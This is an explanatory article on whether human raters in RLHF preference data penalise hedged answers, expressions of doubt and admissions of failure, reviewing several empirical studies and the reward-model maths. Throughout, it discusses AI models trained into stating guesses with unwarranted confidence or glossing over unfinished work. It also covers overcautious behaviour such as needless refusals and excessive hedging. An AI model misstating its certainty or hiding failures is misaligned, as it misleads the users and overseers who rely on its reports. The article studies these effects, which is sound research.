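# Human rater bias against hedging, uncertainty and admitted failure in preference data

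## How raters' comparisons become training data, and what would count as a bias

Human rater bias against hedging is a suspected distortion in the data that companies use to train AI language models. Developers show people, called raters (or annotators, labelers or crowdworkers), two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. Raters may mark down answers that express doubt or admit failure, and overlook errors in answers that sound sure. A model trained on such choices would sound more certain than its accuracy warrants.

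Studies disagree on whether raters penalize hedging, uncertainty and admitted failure, and how strongly. To weigh those studies, readers need to know how a rater's choice becomes a training signal. They also need a definition of bias that doesn't include the ordinary preference for a straight answer when it is right.

### From a choice to a score

Preference data consist of prompts, each with two or more answers and a label for the one a rater preferred. In a pair, the preferred answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected such labels for short summaries of Reddit posts. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. They then compared the two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Most pairs had only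 one rater. On a subset that the researchers also labeled, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement, so the labels are informative but noisy.

Other projects collect several comparisons at once. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

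Preference data leaves out much of what raters think about the answers they compare. Even when raters use a scale with several degrees of preference, developers commonly keep only which answer won, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The chosen answer only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces allow no ties, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a rater who is unsure but has to pick may produce a label that reflects no preference. If a hedged and an unhedged answer are otherwise alike, a slight reaction to the wording can decide the label, and the label won't record why the rater chose that answer.

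The next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Write r_A and r_B for the numbers it gives to two answers. The standard assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. To fit the model, developers adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs.

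Suppose 100 raters compare "The bridge opened in 1932" with "I think the bridge opened in 1932", and 60 choose the version without "I think". If d is the reward model's score for that version minus its score for the hedged one, the average loss is −0.6 log sigmoid(d) − 0.4 log sigmoid(−d). This is smallest where sigmoid(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In practice nobody buys 100 labels for one pair. If the reward model learns such a gap, it does so from thousands of different pairs in which one answer happens to hedge more than the other.

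Finally the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores highly. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon and colleagues did not maximize the raw score. They maximized

r − β log(p_new / p_old),

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities of the answer under the model in training and under the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its weight.

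That weight strongly affects how far a small preference among raters can shift the model. Under this objective, the best attainable model multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales, so a score gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(0.41/β). With β = 1 the factor is 1.5, and a model that began with even odds would end up with the raters' own 60/40 split. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs, which makes the factor larger than 3,000. Actual training stops short of this optimum, and hedging is only one of many things that affect the score, so the full effect is unlikely. But a slight preference among raters can in principle become something the model does almost every time, so the size of a bias in preference data is a poor guide to its size in the model's behaviour.

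The reward model is also what Lambert calls a proxy objective. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized too hard against an earlier version of their reward model, its predictions of quality diverged from the raters' actual preferences and eventually became negatively correlated with them.

### Hedges, refusals, questions and admissions

A response can fall short of a confident answer in several ways, which studies often group together. A hedge gives an answer but signals doubt about it, with words such as "I think" or "it might be". A strengthener, such as "I'm certain", signals confidence, and a plain statement contains neither. A refusal declines the request, usually on grounds of safety or policy. A clarifying question asks for something the model needs before it can answer well. An admission of inability states that the model does not know the answer or lacks the means to find it, such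 as access to live flight data. An admission of failure states that the model tried the task but completed only part of it or none.

These kinds of response get merged partly because their wording overlaps. "I can't" may open a refusal or an admission of inability, and a phrase search will count both. Yet a sensible rater would treat them differently, and OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, sets separate expectations for several of them. If the model has a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong, it should say "I think" or "I believe". If it has no leading guess, the Spec suggests "I don't know" or "I was unable to solve" (a list that also groups inability with failure). If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the model may reasonably ask which team they mean. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should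 assume New York, answer, and mention the assumption, and stopping to ask counts as a violation. A rater who rejects the question about Rochester is following a reasonable rule and shows no bias against uncertainty.

One of OpenAI's examples, a hard competition math problem, distinguishes being unable to solve a problem from responding badly to it. An answer that tries two approaches, reports that neither worked and offers to continue has "minor issues". A confident wrong solution is a violation, and so is saying "This question is too hard for me" without attempting the problem.

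An admission of failure can be free of doubt, as in "Two of the nine tests still fail." Evidence about how people respond to hedges such as "I think" therefore does not establish how they respond to accurate reports of unfinished work. That second question is the one that matters for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and then report on the result. A rater who rejects a report of failing tests may dislike the candour or may want the version of the work in which all the tests pass. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to hold the work fixed and vary only the report.

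### When a preference for directness is a bias

A correct answer stated directly is more useful than the same answer with a doubt attached, because the reader can act on it without checking. A preference for it is legitimate. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, a study of biases in reward models, build this into their standard. Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for expressed uncertainty. An unbiased reward model that is capable of the task should then score answers as follows:

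r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

The best answer is correct and direct, followed by correct and hedged, then wrong and hedged, and finally wrong and direct. OpenAI ranks its own models' answers the same way, with "no answer" between a hedged right answer and a hedged wrong one. The standard also applies to human raters, provided they can judge the task.

Four types of answer make six possible pairs, and a wrong choice does not mean the same thing in each.

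| The two answers | Better answer | What it suggests if raters pick the other |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and direct; correct and hedged | Direct | They favour hedging for its own sake |
| Correct and direct; wrong and direct | Correct | They missed an error; hedging plays no part |
| Correct and hedged; wrong and hedged | Correct | They missed an error; hedging plays no part |
| Correct and direct; wrong and hedged | Correct | They missed an error, or favour hedging |
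| Correct and hedged; wrong and direct | Correct | They missed an error, or mark down hedging |
| Wrong and hedged; wrong and direct | Hedged | They mark down hedging |

The clearest test of a bias against hedging is to have raters compare two wrong answers, one hedged and one direct. The most damaging case is when raters prefer a direct wrong answer to a hedged correct one, but attributing that preference to the hedge requires a control that measures how often the same raters miss the same error when the correct answer is also direct.

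Even then, accuracy can drop without violating the ordering. Suppose the proper scores are 2 for the correct direct answer, 1.5 for the correct hedged one and 0 for the wrong direct one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose the correct answer over the wrong one 88% of the time when it is direct and 82% of the time when it is hedged. Both rates are consistent with the ordering, which fails only when raters choose the wrong direct answer more than half the time.

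Comparing a direct answer with a hedged one is harder when raters cannot tell whether the answer is right, which is often the case. Let p be the chance that it is right, a the usefulness lost by hedging when it is right, and b the harm prevented by hedging when it is wrong. The direct version is then better on average if p × a > (1 − p) × b, or equivalently if p > b / (a + b). If an unhedged error does four times as much harm as a needless hedge, the direct version is better on average only when the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. This threshold is low for a pub quiz and very high for a drug dose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point informally, saying that people may want caution in a safety-critical domain but dislike it in casual conversation.

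So the 60/40 split over the bridge is not by itself evidence of bias. If most answers of that kind are right, sensible raters would produce roughly that split. The same is true when hedges appear more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones. A model may well hedge more where it knows less, and its hedged answers would then lose partly because they are worse. Unlike simple counts, studies that record whether each answer was correct, or that change only the wording, can separate these explanations.

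### The strong version of the claim

Some writers state the bias as a settled fact. In *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical paper on why language models fabricate so confidently, DeVilling (2025) writes, without a citation, that raters "penalize responses that admit uncertainty or say 'I don't know.'" DeVilling later adds that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over a hedged but accurate one, and that they "consistently prefer" assertive answers to hedged ones. DeVilling cites the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues for both of these later claims.

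That study does not support them. Its raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, and its experiments varied factors such as model size, training method and summary length, but did not compare hedged wording with confident wording. The description of its nine-point scale uses the word "confident", but only to refer to the rater's confidence in the choice.

The nearest thing to support is a single example, a post by a bride who dreads shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary stated, inaccurately, that she had doubts about trying on dresses, and also covered her worries about the bridal party. The other was entirely accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. Stiennon and colleagues had picked this case out of ten disputed ones to illustrate a trade-off between accuracy and coverage,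 and their instructions told raters to give the essence of a post more weight than accuracy. Neither summary hedges its own claims. The accurate one does begin with "I think", but the words report the bride's fear. (A program that counts hedging phrases would probably score it as a hedge all the same.)

DeVilling also writes that rewarding "I don't know" in training makes models more truthful but makes them seem less helpful, citing *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021). *Truthful AI* covers definitions, evaluation methods, costs and benefits, governance and possible technical directions, so it is an odd source for an experimental result.

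DeVilling cites a third reference, the InstructGPT paper, for the stages of RLHF, but in it Ouyang and colleagues also describe a model that hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame, since they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning candour about the limits of one's knowledge. This is a conjecture about a few examples, which they did not test by measurement. It at least suggests that what raters reward depends on what their employer asks for, which makes it harder to generalise about raters.

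The strong claim could still be true. DeVilling describes the paper as conceptual and its examples as illustrative, and elsewhere makes the milder claim that raters "don't consistently reward" humility, which is much easier to defend. Outsiders can't check the strong claim against the data behind most current models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

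*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that raters in the public datasets examined marked down hedges but showed no corresponding preference for strengtheners. A dislike of expressed doubt and a liking for expressed certainty therefore need separate evidence.

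## Assertive and hesitant answers: which errors raters miss

A confident tone can keep raters from noticing a mistake, so they may choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one even if they don't dislike doubt. To test this, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers in cautious and authoritative tones, asked raters to mark the errors, and checked some of the answers themselves. Raters marked the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, but the researchers found about twice as many in those as in the cautious ones.

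### What an overall score leaves out

Before varying the tone, Hosking and colleagues tested which errors lower raters' overall scores. They collected 900 answers from four language models of the time and from human writers. The tasks were to summarize a news article, write a product description or give instructions for an everyday task. One group of raters checked each answer for ten types of error, such as a false statement, a misrepresentation of the prompt, repetition, or refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

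The researchers then used Lasso regression to predict the scores from the error marks. In its usual form, this method picks the weights w that minimize

(1/2n) Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + α Σ |w|,

where n is the number of answers and each weight estimates how many points an error takes off the score. The second term pulls every weight towards zero and removes the small ones altogether. Hosking and colleagues set α to 0.01.

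Refusal lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt also lowered it, but by much less. Four error types, including harmful content and bad grammar, had zero weight, but they were also the rarest, so we can infer little about whether raters care about them. If an error type appears in a share p of answers and is unrelated to the other types, the regression penalty shrinks its weight by about α / (p(1 − p)), where α is the penalty's strength. For an error in 1% of answers, that is a whole point on the five-point scale, enough to hide a serious effect. Raters marked refusals in about 2% of answers and factual errors in about 6%, so the penalty reduced refusal's weight by roughly 0.5 points and that of factual errors by roughly 0.2. Refusal had the largest weight despite this larger reduction, which makes the result more convincing.

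This doesn't show that raters punish honest admissions of inability. The prompts set ordinary writing tasks, so a refusal was simply a failure to help. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, gives the example of a chatbot that apologizes and declines to explain how to bake a banana cake. The instructions also told raters not to count a poor attempt, such as a bad summary, as a refusal.

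The small weight on factual errors could mean that raters care little about them or rarely notice them. The raters who gave overall scores had no instruction to look anything up. Inconsistent marking could also contribute, because it makes errors appear to affect overall scores less than they do. When several raters judged the same answer, their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement.

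*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), another experiment from the same year, suggests that failure to notice errors is a large part of it. Wu and Aji planted errors in answers to 40 questions that needed no special expertise. Some of the errors were absurd. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. They had 377 crowd raters compare answers in pairs and converted the choices into Elo ratings. Correct answers reached 1091 and answers with several major errors 1025. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap implies that the crowd chose the correct answer only 59% of the time (counting a tie as half). For 20 expert raters, who all held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, the ratings were 1162 and 892, which implies 83%. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings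 are less precise.

Crowd raters gave more weight to length than to correctness, rating the answers with major errors above correct answers half as long, which scored only 970. When Wu and Aji asked separately about accuracy, crowd raters still rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as high as short correct ones (963). In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small study with several rounds of evaluation, evaluators similarly took dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

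### Changing the tone

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues put a hidden instruction before each prompt, except in a baseline condition. They used four instructions. In one, they told the model to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it did not know the topic. In another, they asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, as if from someone very knowledgeable. In the other two, they asked for simple or complex language. Five models produced 1,500 answers, and raters supplied 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group marked errors, another gave overall scores, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

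An instruction to sound uncertain might also change how often a model is wrong. To allow for this, the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and used the results as an estimate of the true rate. The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that the raters and the researchers each marked as containing an error. "Inconsistency" means misrepresenting something in the prompt, such as a fact in the article to summarize.

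| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: raters | Researchers | Gap | Inconsistencies: raters | Researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| None (baseline) | 4.3 | 20.3 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 15.2 | 10.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 22.3 | 2.6 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 19.9 | 4.1 | 16.7 | 12.6 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 14.3 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 7.8 |

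Raters marked fewer errors than the researchers did in every condition, and the gap was largest for authoritative answers. Hosking and colleagues conclude that raters trust assertive answers more and are less likely to spot their errors.

The gaps overstate the effect of tone, though. When answers contain more errors, raters have more to miss, so the gap grows even if they always catch the same share. At baseline, raters marked about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. If that share had held throughout, the gap would have been about 10 points for cautious answers and 19 for authoritative ones, so a good part of the pattern comes from how many errors the researchers found. The raters' marks are better evidence of tone's effect, because raters marked more errors where the researchers found fewer. They marked errors in 7.1% of cautious answers and 2.2% of authoritative ones,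 whereas a constant share would predict 2.6% and 5.2%.

Hosking and colleagues counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in the baseline answers (12.5% against 20.3%), yet raters marked more (7.1% against 4.3%). This surprised the researchers. They explain the lower true rate by noting that cautious answers tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. This doesn't explain why raters thought the cautious answers were less accurate.

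### Why a hesitant answer looks wrong

Raters may have been following a sensible rule, to be more suspicious of hedged answers, in a setting where it fails. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of models' unprompted answers, found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, against 40.2% of unhedged ones. Hosking and colleagues removed this link by instructing the model to hedge whether or not its answer was likely to be right.

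Even in ordinary use, hedging is a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a rater who suspected only hedged answers would miss most errors. The degree of hedging scored 0.56 at separating right from wrong answers, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an even weaker link (a correlation of 0.064) between how assertive an explanation sounds and the model's internal certainty.

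Raters' overall impression of an answer may also affect how they judge its specific qualities. As an attention check in their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These deserved low marks for relevance, but raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers. The researchers suspect that raters quickly decide an answer is bad and then assume it contains errors. Raters could make the same assumption about a cautious answer that seems unhelpful.

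Some cautious answers really were bad. Asked how to make sloe gin, Command 52B said under the cautious instruction that it didn't know much about sloe gin, and explained ordinary gin instead. It also wrongly claimed that distilling removes the alcohol and leaves the flavours. Its baseline answer gave a full recipe but wrongly called sloes "prune plums". Readers can easily miss that mistake in a confident list of ingredients, whereas the cautious answer's opening has already put them on guard for the error about distilling.

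*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the effect of a hedge from the effect of a bad answer more cleanly. People judged messages in which an AI worker reported its moves in a shared task. When the experimenters placed hedges only on wrong moves, acceptance of those moves fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct moves hardly changed (79% to 74%, not statistically significant). When the worker instead placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, it hedged some correct moves, and people's estimate that such a move was correct fell from 81.9 to 59.3 on a 100-point scale. The estimate for hedged wrong moves fell less, from 61.5 to 51.9. Readers therefore mark down correct work because of a hedge, but well-placed hedges help them reject bad work.

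A visible label can have a similar effect without any change in wording. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) labeled chatbot answers as high or low confidence. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the label and actual correctness had about the same effect on perceived accuracy, and neither effect was large.

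### How much weight the experiment can bear

The researchers checked few answers in each condition. Their factual error rates correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 authoritative ones. If cautious and baseline answers were equally accurate, samples of this size would still show a difference as large as the observed one more than a quarter of the time. The claim that cautious answers had fewer real errors than the baseline is therefore tentative. The evidence for a contrast between cautious and authoritative answers is stronger. Their gaps differ by about 17 points, a little over two standard errors on a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent.

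The paper's authors also did those checks themselves, knowing the hypothesis and able to tell each answer's condition from its tone. Hosking says that their "vested interest" made them check each output carefully, but it might also have made them search hardest where they expected hidden errors. However, they found their highest rate of factual errors, 25.0%, in the simple-language answers, which counts against this worry because they had hypothesized that *complex* language would win undeserved trust. Wu and Aji's experts, who had no stake in the result, also did much better, which makes it plausible that careful readers find errors that crowd raters overlook.

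The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% of answers to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the error comparison because raters find them hard to interpret, and they report that including them doesn't significantly change the conclusions. But if models refused mainly the prompts they knew least about, the remaining cautious answers were to easier prompts, which could lower their true error rate even if the tone had no effect.

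Length adds to the difficulty, because the researchers counted answers containing an error rather than errors per claim. If every claim a model makes has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error and an answer with three claims has a 6% chance, even though the model is equally reliable in both.

The error-detection rates may also understate how well individual raters spotted errors. In the first experiment, which the second largely copied, four raters judged each answer and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half an error. If each rater had an independent 20% chance of spotting an error, this rule would register it only about 10% of the time. Raters received £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and median pay exceeded £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they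 were supposed to read the prompt and both answers, consider every error type, and look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Crowd work on these terms is common, but the findings may not apply to raters with more time or knowledge.

Asking raters to mark errors may make their overall scores reflect errors better. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores from raters who also marked errors tracked the error marks more closely than scores from a separate group did. They attributed this to priming, meaning that checking for errors made raters give them more weight. Part of the difference may only reflect that one person's marks and scores tend to agree. And if tone distorts the marks, scores that follow them more closely will be distorted too.

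### Assertiveness, quality and RLHF

Across the answers in the second experiment, the correlation between rated assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Assertiveness therefore statistically accounts for a little under half of the variation in quality scores. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether raters reward an assertive tone or good answers come across as assertive. The wording of the task probably strengthened the correlation, because it asked under the heading "Persuasiveness" how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, and a good answer is usually persuasive.

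The researchers set the tone through hidden instructions, which makes its effect a little easier to isolate. Raters gave the cautious answers the lowest quality scores of any condition and the authoritative answers slightly higher scores than the baseline. But besides adding doubt, the cautious instruction led to more refusals, shorter answers and more text that strayed from the request, and raters had good reason to dislike some of this. They also generally preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. The low scores for cautious answers are therefore weak evidence that raters penalize hedging itself.

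Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that RLHF makes models more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. It also changed its style more when told to.

This comparison is weak evidence because the two models differ in size, developer and training data. Command 52B was also trained on preference scores, though without the same kind of reinforcement learning. Llama 2 was sometimes cautious, too. When asked about sloe gin with no instruction on tone, it warned that making the drink at home might be illegal and advised against trying. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and propose a test on models built from the same base model. They also point out that Command 52B received good quality scores while sounding less assertive, so high quality doesn't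 require an assertive tone.

### A later test with the content held fixed

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with current models and independent expert raters. The closest later test is *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which fixed several weaknesses in the earlier design. The researchers took step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes, left some unchanged, and planted one of three kinds of error in the others (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). They then swapped individual words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "obvious"). The versions differed in length by an average of only 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words). Each of 800 participants saw a single explanation and answered whether it contained a factual or logical error.

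| Tone | Explanations flagged as containing an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people in this experiment less likely to report an error, in line with the earlier result. In the statistical model, it cut the odds of a report by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Reporting was 3.4 points higher with hedged wording than with neutral wording, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

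The percentages include explanations without errors, so they don't measure detection alone. Participants mistakenly flagged 15.5% of these, so confident wording may partly have made them less willing to flag any explanation. Park and colleagues found the largest effect of tone on explanations with a missing step, which suggests that participants did miss real errors. Missing steps were already the hardest errors to catch. Participants flagged 39.4% of them, compared with 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details.

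General impressions affected these judgements too. Among explanations with no planted flaw, people flagged 4% when the verdict matched the label in the benchmark that supplied the scenes, and 27% when it didn't. Disagreeing with a conclusion seems to make its reasoning look faulty, much as an answer to the wrong prompt looked false to Hosking's raters.

Tone had no measurable effect on agreement or trust, which are closer than error-spotting to the choice that preference data record. But the experiment was too small to detect the effect one would expect from missed errors, so this result doesn't show that they leave overall judgements unchanged. Among people who saw flawed explanations, those who flagged an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, and those who missed it gave 3.12. If confident wording makes 6.5% of people miss an error, and each miss adds 1.13 points of trust, the average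 rises by only about 0.07 points, well within the margin of error of nearly 0.2 on each average.

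## Hedging words in chosen and rejected answers

Raters' dislike of hedging affects training only if it shows up in the labels that developers train on. *Relying on the Unreliable*, by Zhou, Hwang, Ren and Sap, is the usual source for the claim that raters are biased against uncertainty. The researchers searched four preference datasets for phrases of doubt (hedges) and certainty (strengtheners), and compared how often these occurred in chosen and rejected texts. Both were slightly more common in rejected texts, although the researchers had expected strengtheners to be more common in chosen ones.

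### Finding hedges by pattern matching

Zhou and colleagues built the list of phrases from a different kind of text, models' answers to exam questions. In an earlier part of the paper, they put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude. In most of their 49 prompts, they told the model to express how certain it was. They noted the expressions of confidence in the answers and wrote regular expressions (search patterns that can match several variants of a phrase) to find them automatically. They then checked a random sample of 100 by hand. After six rounds of this, accuracy was above 90% and the list contained 105 hedges and 76 strengtheners. The most common hedges in chat models' answers were "I'm not sure" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and the most common strengtheners were "I am confident" and "I am certain".

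Patterns that work on exam answers can fail on other text. Zhou and colleagues warn that other researchers may need to adapt their patterns, but they don't report repeating their manual check on the preference data. One of the four datasets consists of summaries of Reddit posts, often written in the poster's own voice. In such a summary, "I don't know whether to tell my sister" contains one of the most common hedges but doesn't express doubt about the summary's accuracy. "I know", the third most common strengthener, has the same problem.

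Negation can also cause miscounts. "Completely certain" is on the list of strengtheners and "not completely certain" is on the list of hedges, so a careless search would count the second phrase as both. Among later papers, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) subtracts negated phrases and phrases that sit inside longer ones, such as "certain" in "almost certain". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) discards a match if any of the three words before it is a negation like "not" or "never". Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they handled negation, though their manual checks would probably have exposed frequent errors in the exam answers.

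The list also includes phrases that are not strictly hedges. "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" may introduce a guess, but they may also be the whole response. A rater who rejects a response with no guess may simply want an answer.

If false matches are unrelated to raters' choices, they make any real effect of hedging look smaller. Suppose texts with a matched hedging word win 47% of the time, but half of those texts contain only false matches and win 50% of the time. The half that really hedge must then win 44% of the time.

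### What the counts imply

The table gives the reported percentages for the four datasets combined. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so the two groups are the same size, and the share of hedged texts that were chosen is 4.47 / (4.47 + 5.02), or 47.1%. The last column is the natural logarithm of the odds of being chosen, which is on the same scale as the difference between two reward-model scores.

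| Wording | In chosen texts | In rejected texts | Share of texts with this wording that won | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% | −0.12 |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% | −0.08 |

In 10,000 pairs, about 447 chosen texts and 502 rejected texts would contain a hedge. Reversing the label on 28 of those pairs would remove the difference. Zhou and colleagues mention swapping labels as a possible remedy, but caution that it could introduce new, unknown biases.

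Both differences are statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but with this much data even a very small difference can be significant. On a rough calculation that treats the texts as independent, about 11,500 pairs are enough to make a gap of 0.55 percentage points significant. The effect is small compared with the imagined 60/40 split over the date of the bridge, which had log-odds of 0.41.

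A small effect in the labels can still grow in training. With β at 0.05, as in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, a score gap of 0.12 would in theory multiply the odds of the unhedged version by about ten, though actual training would increase them less.

Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of texts with different wording. Raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether these figures are percentage points or relative differences. If they are percentage points, raters chose hedged texts over plain ones 45.5% of the time, a log-odds gap of 0.18. If they are relative differences, raters did so nearly 48% of the time, a gap of 0.09.

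The overall counts fit the first reading better. When both texts in a pair hedge, one hedged text wins and one loses, which pulls the overall share towards 50%. Pairs in which only one text hedges should therefore show a gap at least as large as the overall 0.12, which is consistent with a gap of 0.18 but not 0.09.

### A penalty for doubt and a taste for certainty

Raters could favour confident language in two ways. They might penalise doubt, rating answers hedged with "I'm not sure" below plain statements, or they might reward certainty, rating answers strengthened with "I'm certain" above plain statements. Comparing only hedged answers with strengthened ones doesn't show which bias is present.

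Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not in favor of certainty. Plain statements did best, and strengtheners appeared slightly more often in rejected texts than in chosen ones. Citing the paper as evidence that raters reward confident phrases therefore gets the result backwards. DeVilling's claim that raters "consistently prefer" assertive answers to hedged ones is also too strong for these data, in which strengthened texts beat hedged ones by about 54 to 46.

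Even the asymmetry between doubt and certainty is less secure than this conclusion suggests. Hedged and strengthened texts did about equally badly against plain texts. If a single Bradley-Terry score described each kind of wording, they should tie with each other, but there was an 8% gap between them. The three comparisons use different pairs, so they needn't fit on one scale. But pairs with a hedge on one side and a strengthener on the other must be rare. If the two kinds of wording occur independently, 100,000 pairs would contain only about 270 of them, and a 54/46 split among 270 pairs could easily be chance. The paper gives no margin of error for this comparison. Perhaps raters mildly dislike any remark about confidence, whether it expresses doubt or certainty.

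An experiment in the same paper helps explain why strengtheners bring no advantage. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people in the United States about little-known national capitals. For each of 106 questions, participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on 86% of plain openings, 89% of strengthened ones and 9.5% of hedged ones. A plain statement already sounds confident, so "I'm certain" adds little. Some strengtheners did no better than a plain opening. For example, participants relied on "I am sure it's" 84% of the time.

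This would explain indifference between plain and strengthened answers, but not why raters slightly preferred the plain ones. It also shows how a penalty for doubt alone could cause harm. A model that learns to drop "I'm not sure" will state its guesses plainly, and readers will take them as confident answers even if it never learns to write "I'm certain". Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models used more strengtheners than hedges after RLHF, while the earlier versions used more hedges, but the counts in the preference data don't explain an increase in strengtheners.

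Readers' reliance on hedged answers varies widely with the hedge. Participants relied on answers phrased "I believe it's" 64% of the time, "I think it's" 44%, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4%. If raters respond to these phrases as differently as readers do, an average across all hedged texts could combine a substantial penalty for strong doubt with almost none for a mild "I believe". Zhou and colleagues don't break the dataset counts down by phrase.

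Choosing whether to rely on an answer is also different from choosing between answers, as a rater does. Participants who looked up a hedged answer would not necessarily have preferred the same answer without the hedge. In a later version of the game, they gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking it up. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers, the hedges helped participants by discouraging reliance: they learned to look up almost every hedged answer and were right in 97% of their decisions overall.

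Participants in the first version of the capitals game could judge only by the opening words, which probably exaggerated the effect of a hedge. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, where people judged an AI worker's reported moves in a shared task, misplaced hedges on correct moves cut acceptance from 87% to 49%. That drop is only about half the difference between plain and hedged openings in the capitals game. Raters who compare two complete answers have still more to judge by, which is consistent with the weak effect of hedging in the preference data.

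### Whether the hedge caused the choice

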